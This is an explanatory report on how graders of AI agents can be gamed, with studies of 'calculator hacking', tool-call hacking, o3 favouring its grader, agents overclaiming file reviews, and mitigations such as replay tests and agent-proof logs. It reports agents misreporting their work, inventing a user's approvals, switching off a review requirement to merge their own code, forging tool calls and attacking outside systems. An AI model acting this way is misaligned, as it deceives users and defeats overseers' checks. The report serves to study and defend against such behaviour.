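As on ToolSandbox's impossible tasks, Mistral 7B scored well by doing very little. It hallucinated almost nothing, mainly because it stopped when it could not continue, and its overall accuracy was 1.5%. The scores are more informative for more capable agents. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini were both about 53% accurate, but GPT-4.1 adapted to 81% of tool failures and o3-mini to only 63%.

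### The cost of reading every run

Some methods call a language model several times for each run, which becomes expensive when a company wants to grade all its traffic. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a tool built at Huawei that makes one call per run. Coded rules first mark each step as normal, a warning or an error. The tool then removes repeated text and shortens the longest tool results, starting with those from normal steps, until the run fits in 50,000 characters.

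The researchers compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, which makes several calls per run, on 73 failed runs. With GPT-5-mini as the judge in both, LiteTrajEval cost $0.42 and took 1,840 seconds in total, while AgentRx cost $2.46 and took 15,990 seconds. In the runs where it reported a problem, LiteTrajEval came within three steps of 82% to 83% of the faults that people had marked. AgentRx did so for 45% on one set of tasks and 59% on the other.

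The savings are convincing, but the accuracy figures don't measure false alarms. All 73 runs had failed, so a judge that reported a fault in every run would have had a perfect detection rate. The 8B judge came close to this at the support desk. The score for locating faults also doesn't penalize naming extra steps. In the published example, LiteTrajEval named three steps and AgentRx named one.

Shortening the normal steps first could also hide a corrupt success. An agent that skips a required check produces no error message, so the steps around the omission look normal and are shortened first when a run is too long.

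A language model may be unnecessary for a narrow question. Advani trained simple word-frequency classifiers to find runs in which the agent falsely claimed success. For the same amount of human review, the classifiers found four to eight times as many of these runs as the best LLM judge did.

A judge's findings are also useless if nothing acts on them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's judge could score only whether the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalized the conversation. In 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes about problems with order confirmations or the contents of the cart. The rubric had no category for such problems, so the judge recorded 113 of them as faults of tone. The system's release check did not use the judge's scores. It tested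 only for crashes, missing replies and a few fixed conditions, and it passed all 220 conversations.

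## Agents that go through the graded step without doing its work

A grader's errors matter more when developers train an agent on the grader's scores, because the agent learns to do whatever earns a good score. If training rewards a step for appearing in the run, an agent can learn to produce the step without doing the work it should involve.

### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking". The record of such a response contains a real browser call, so a grader that checks only for a browser call would pass it.

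In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues classed the behavior as a new form of reward hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but did not trace it to a particular reward. A plausible explanation is that training rewarded use of the web tool without checking what the model used it for. Adding two numbers in the browser would earn that reward with less work than finding and reading sources. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which fits this explanation, since a sum has no web page to cite.

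The June paper tests a way to find such behavior before a model is released. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, remove its last response, and have the new model write a replacement. An automated audit searches the replacements for new kinds of misbehavior, and LLM judges count how often each kind occurs. In hindsight, the audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 reached users. That is encouraging but thin evidence for the method, because it is only one case. OpenAI knows of no other new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, about 1.3 million with four models.

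OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study. Williams and colleagues measured 11.0 cases per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 (about one in 2,800) with GPT-5.4. These rates count all responses, including those that never used the browser, so the rate among those that did must be higher.

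The simulation had predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4, falling to 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate tripled. Williams and colleagues blame most of the error on differences between the simulation and the live system.

Calculator hacking is a small part of the larger problem of deception, which OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. By that definition, GPT-5.2 was deceptive in 1.6% of production traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1.

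### Why the cheapest version of a step wins

Suppose developers train the refund agent by giving it 1 point for a correct final database and a 0.2-point bonus for calling check_eligibility. In the training tasks, 95% of the orders are eligible. The table shows what three ways of working would earn on average.

| Way of working | Points for the result | Points for the call | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
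| Pays without checking | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Checks, ignores the result and pays | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| Checks and follows the result | 1 | 0.2 | 1.20 |

The bonus strongly rewards the agent for making the call, whether or not it reads the result. Only the ineligible orders make reading it worthwhile, and they are worth 0.05 points however large the bonus is. An agent that is still bad at interpreting results can lose even this small advantage. If it refuses every ineligible order but also wrongly refuses more than about 5.3% of the eligible ones, it would earn more by ignoring the result. And if the bonus applied to every call, the agent could earn more by checking the same order repeatedly.

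Tests can push an agent toward unnecessary steps in a similar way. Anthropic warns that developers who test only whether an agent searches the web when it should may end up with one that searches for almost everything. In such a test, the agent loses points for missed searches but not for needless ones.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied empty steps in research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other collections of documents. Developers typically train these agents by reinforcement learning with a reward of this form:

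R = λ × R_format + (1 − λ) × R_answer

R_format rewards well-formed steps and tool calls, R_answer rewards a correct final answer, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither reward depends on whether the agent used what a search returned. An agent that already knows the answer can run a well-formed search, ignore the results and still get the full reward.

Ma and colleagues call this tool-call hacking. Some of the calls have no effect on the agent's reasoning. Agents also come to rely on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls, whatever the question. The researchers tracked this with a normalized entropy, which is 1 when an agent uses every tool equally often and 0 when it uses only one. The entropy fell during the training of DeepResearcher, an existing research agent.

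That result is suggestive, but an agent might also narrow its choice because it has learned which tool works best. Entropy also doesn't measure how many unnecessary calls the reward produced.

### Models that side with the grader

A model that learns to aim for whatever its grader rewards has a reason to produce empty steps wherever the grader can't tell them from real ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether training makes models more responsive to their graders. It uses versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

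Graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model that serves its grader usually behaves like one that serves its developers. To tell these apart, the researchers gave copies of each version different beliefs by training them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies faced a coding task that made them choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

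| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference shifted the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. The researchers also ran 14 coding tests in which the conflicting preferences were about style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and left out the grader, the effect changed comparatively little over training.

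In one run, a version of o3 found the grader's code in a file in its workspace. The grader checked for a certain programming pattern, so the model added that pattern to its own code, although the pattern had nothing to do with the task. The added code is a clear case of an empty step. Højmark and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it is little evidence of how often such steps occur.

The experiment did not measure how models use required tool calls, and a version with safety training might behave differently. Still, the researchers give a good reason to doubt that more varied training would fix the problem. A model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards gets the same reward as one that shares its developers' aims, so the two can't be distinguished by their reward.

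### Reporting steps that never happened

An empty step leaves a real call in the record, but an agent can also claim a step it never took, which the record then contradicts. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents do this when reviewing files. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Every model could fit all of a task's files into its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

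The researchers ran 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. Code counted a file as opened if the tool results contained at least one line that appears only in that file. An LLM judge then compared the list of opened files with the agent's final report.

Even by this lenient rule, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not disclose the unopened files. That rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

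The researchers had also planted defects in the files. The table shows how many the agents missed.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. The unread text probably explains most of this difference, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the evidence and only 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted they had not read everything missed even more defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

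Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. The lenient rule, which checks only whether the agent opened each file, makes it hard to accuse an agent unfairly. But it would be a bad target for training, because an agent could print one line from each file and still earn the reward.

In 1,200 further runs, Smyth and colleagues told six Claude and GPT models either to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents (other agents that work under the main one) or to do it all themselves. Delegation increased the share of runs that covered every file. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the models failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases.

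These rates don't describe ordinary work. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### False approvals in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research lab Transluce in August 2026, gives rates of misconduct in real use. Transluce studied about 8,600 coding sessions from a public dataset called SWE-chat and from its own work. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent had oversold its success or weakened a monitoring or review process without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol then challenged each verdict of severe misconduct, meaning misconduct that was flagrant or had serious consequences.

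| Behavior | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce, all cases | Transluce, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Evading monitoring or review | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The severe cases include agents that claimed a review had passed before it was complete and agents that made up a person's approval. In one session, the agent had to interview the user and record their decisions for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all 16 questions came back unanswered. The agent invented the user's choices, wrote them up as decisions and saved the file to the project. The user then asked why nobody had consulted them.

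A grader that required the agent to ask questions would have passed this run, since the record contained all 16 calls. The fault appears only when someone compares the supposed decisions with the empty tool results.

In another session, a project's settings required a reviewer to approve any change to the main code. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its own unreviewed code and switched the requirement back on. A grader that checked only the final settings would have found nothing wrong.

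The SWE-chat rates depend heavily on whose sessions are in the dataset. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Most of the sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. The totals that include milder cases are less reliable than the severe rates because GPT-5.6 Sol challenged only the severe verdicts. Transluce says omissions were hard to detect because the judge had to check the whole session to establish that something was missing.

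Neither study shows that training on checkpoints caused these false reports. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they did not test this. Transluce measured how often the behavior occurs but did not study how models learn it.

OpenAI's models provide some indirect evidence about training. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. The change may have helped with impossible tasks, but it did not produce honest reports on these long, tedious ones.

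### Checking that the result was used

The most direct way to detect an empty step is to test whether its result made a difference. *Proof-of-Use* builds this into training. Each search result has an identifier, and after each search the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it used. Code awards +1 if the statement is well formed, the citations match it, and the identifiers are real, and −1 otherwise.

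An agent could fake this step too by citing any identifier on the list. So when the agent calls a result helpful, the system degrades the supporting evidence and gives a further reward based on how far the agent's confidence in the result's helpfulness drops. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6, and no drop earns nothing. Ma and colleagues report that their method reduced tool-call hacking.

The refund shop could run a similar test without citations. It would replay a run up to the eligibility check, change the result from eligible to ineligible, and let the agent continue. If the agent still pays the refund, it isn't using the check. The shop would need to repeat the test several times in a simulated environment so that no real money moves.

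An LLM judge could instead read the run and decide whether the agent used the result. This is simpler, but an agent trained against a judge can learn to fool it, as the Gaia2 agent did with messages full of meaningless code.

Developers can also reject graders that an agent could obviously satisfy without doing the step's work. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which generates tasks and graders for training agents that use computers, scans each grader before accepting it. For example, the scan rejects a grader that awards 0.3 points if a file called report.xlsx exists, because an agent could earn them with an empty file. But the scan looks for known patterns, so it might miss a grader that only requires the file not to be empty.

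### Testing cases where the step is not needed

To deal with the search problem in its Claude.ai product, Anthropic tested both questions that required a search, such as one about the weather, and questions that did not, such as who founded Apple. If a test had 50 questions of each kind, an agent that always searched would score 100% on the first kind but only 50% on the full test. Finding the right balance took Anthropic many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the test.

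Approval requests need the same treatment, since agents can also ask too often. OpenAI tracks a related behavior, "confirmation hacking", in which a model asks for confirmation it doesn't need instead of finishing the task. The rate fell from 45.0 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 17.6 with GPT-5.4.

Two-sided tests catch agents that take a step too often, but not agents that take it and ignore the result. An agent that searched at exactly the right times and ignored every result would pass a test based only on when it searched. Two-sided tests also don't suit a check that the rules require for every order. For that kind of check, the test designers should vary the result instead. In the training example above, raising the share of ineligible orders from 5% to 50% would raise the advantage of following the check's result from 0.05 points to 0.5.

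### Keeping some checks out of training

An agent can't tailor its work to a check it doesn't know about. In *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) compared how agents did on visible tests and on hidden tests that simulated real use of the software. The 30 programming tasks ranged from small data parsers to operating system kernels. Every leading model they tried did very well on the visible tests but systematically failed hidden ones. One agent's solution was a 2,900-line table of memorized test cases.

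The refund shop could apply the same idea to steps by rewarding the eligibility check in training and saving the replay test for evaluation. The replay test would then show whether the agent had learned to use the check's result or only to call the check. If developers later trained on the replay test, or kept choosing whichever version of the agent did best on it, they would need a new test.

A hidden check is also less useful if the model can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or tests. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Hidden checks should therefore work better inside tasks drawn from real use. However, the failed forecast for GPT-5.4 shows that realistic conversations are not enough if the tools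 behave differently.

### Taking evidence from logs the agent cannot write

All these tests assume that the record of the run is genuine, but agents sometimes falsify the evidence. In TheAgentCompany, an agent renamed another user to match the person it was supposed to contact. In one of Transluce's cases, an agent wrote entries in execution logs that only independent agents should have edited.

Smyth and colleagues describe a more serious case, based on an investigation by METR. OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their trajectories, so they tried ways to tamper with those trajectories. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of forged tool calls.

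The harness should therefore record each call and result somewhere the agent can't write. The log also has to be complete. OverclaimBench collects subagents' records before counting opened files. Otherwise, a file that only a subagent had read would look unopened, and an honest report would look false.

A secure log would expose an invented approval or a forged call, but it can't show by itself that a real call served its purpose. To catch calculator hacking, a grader would also need to examine what the model entered in the browser and how it described the result to the user. OpenAI's judges also had access to the model's private reasoning, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent.
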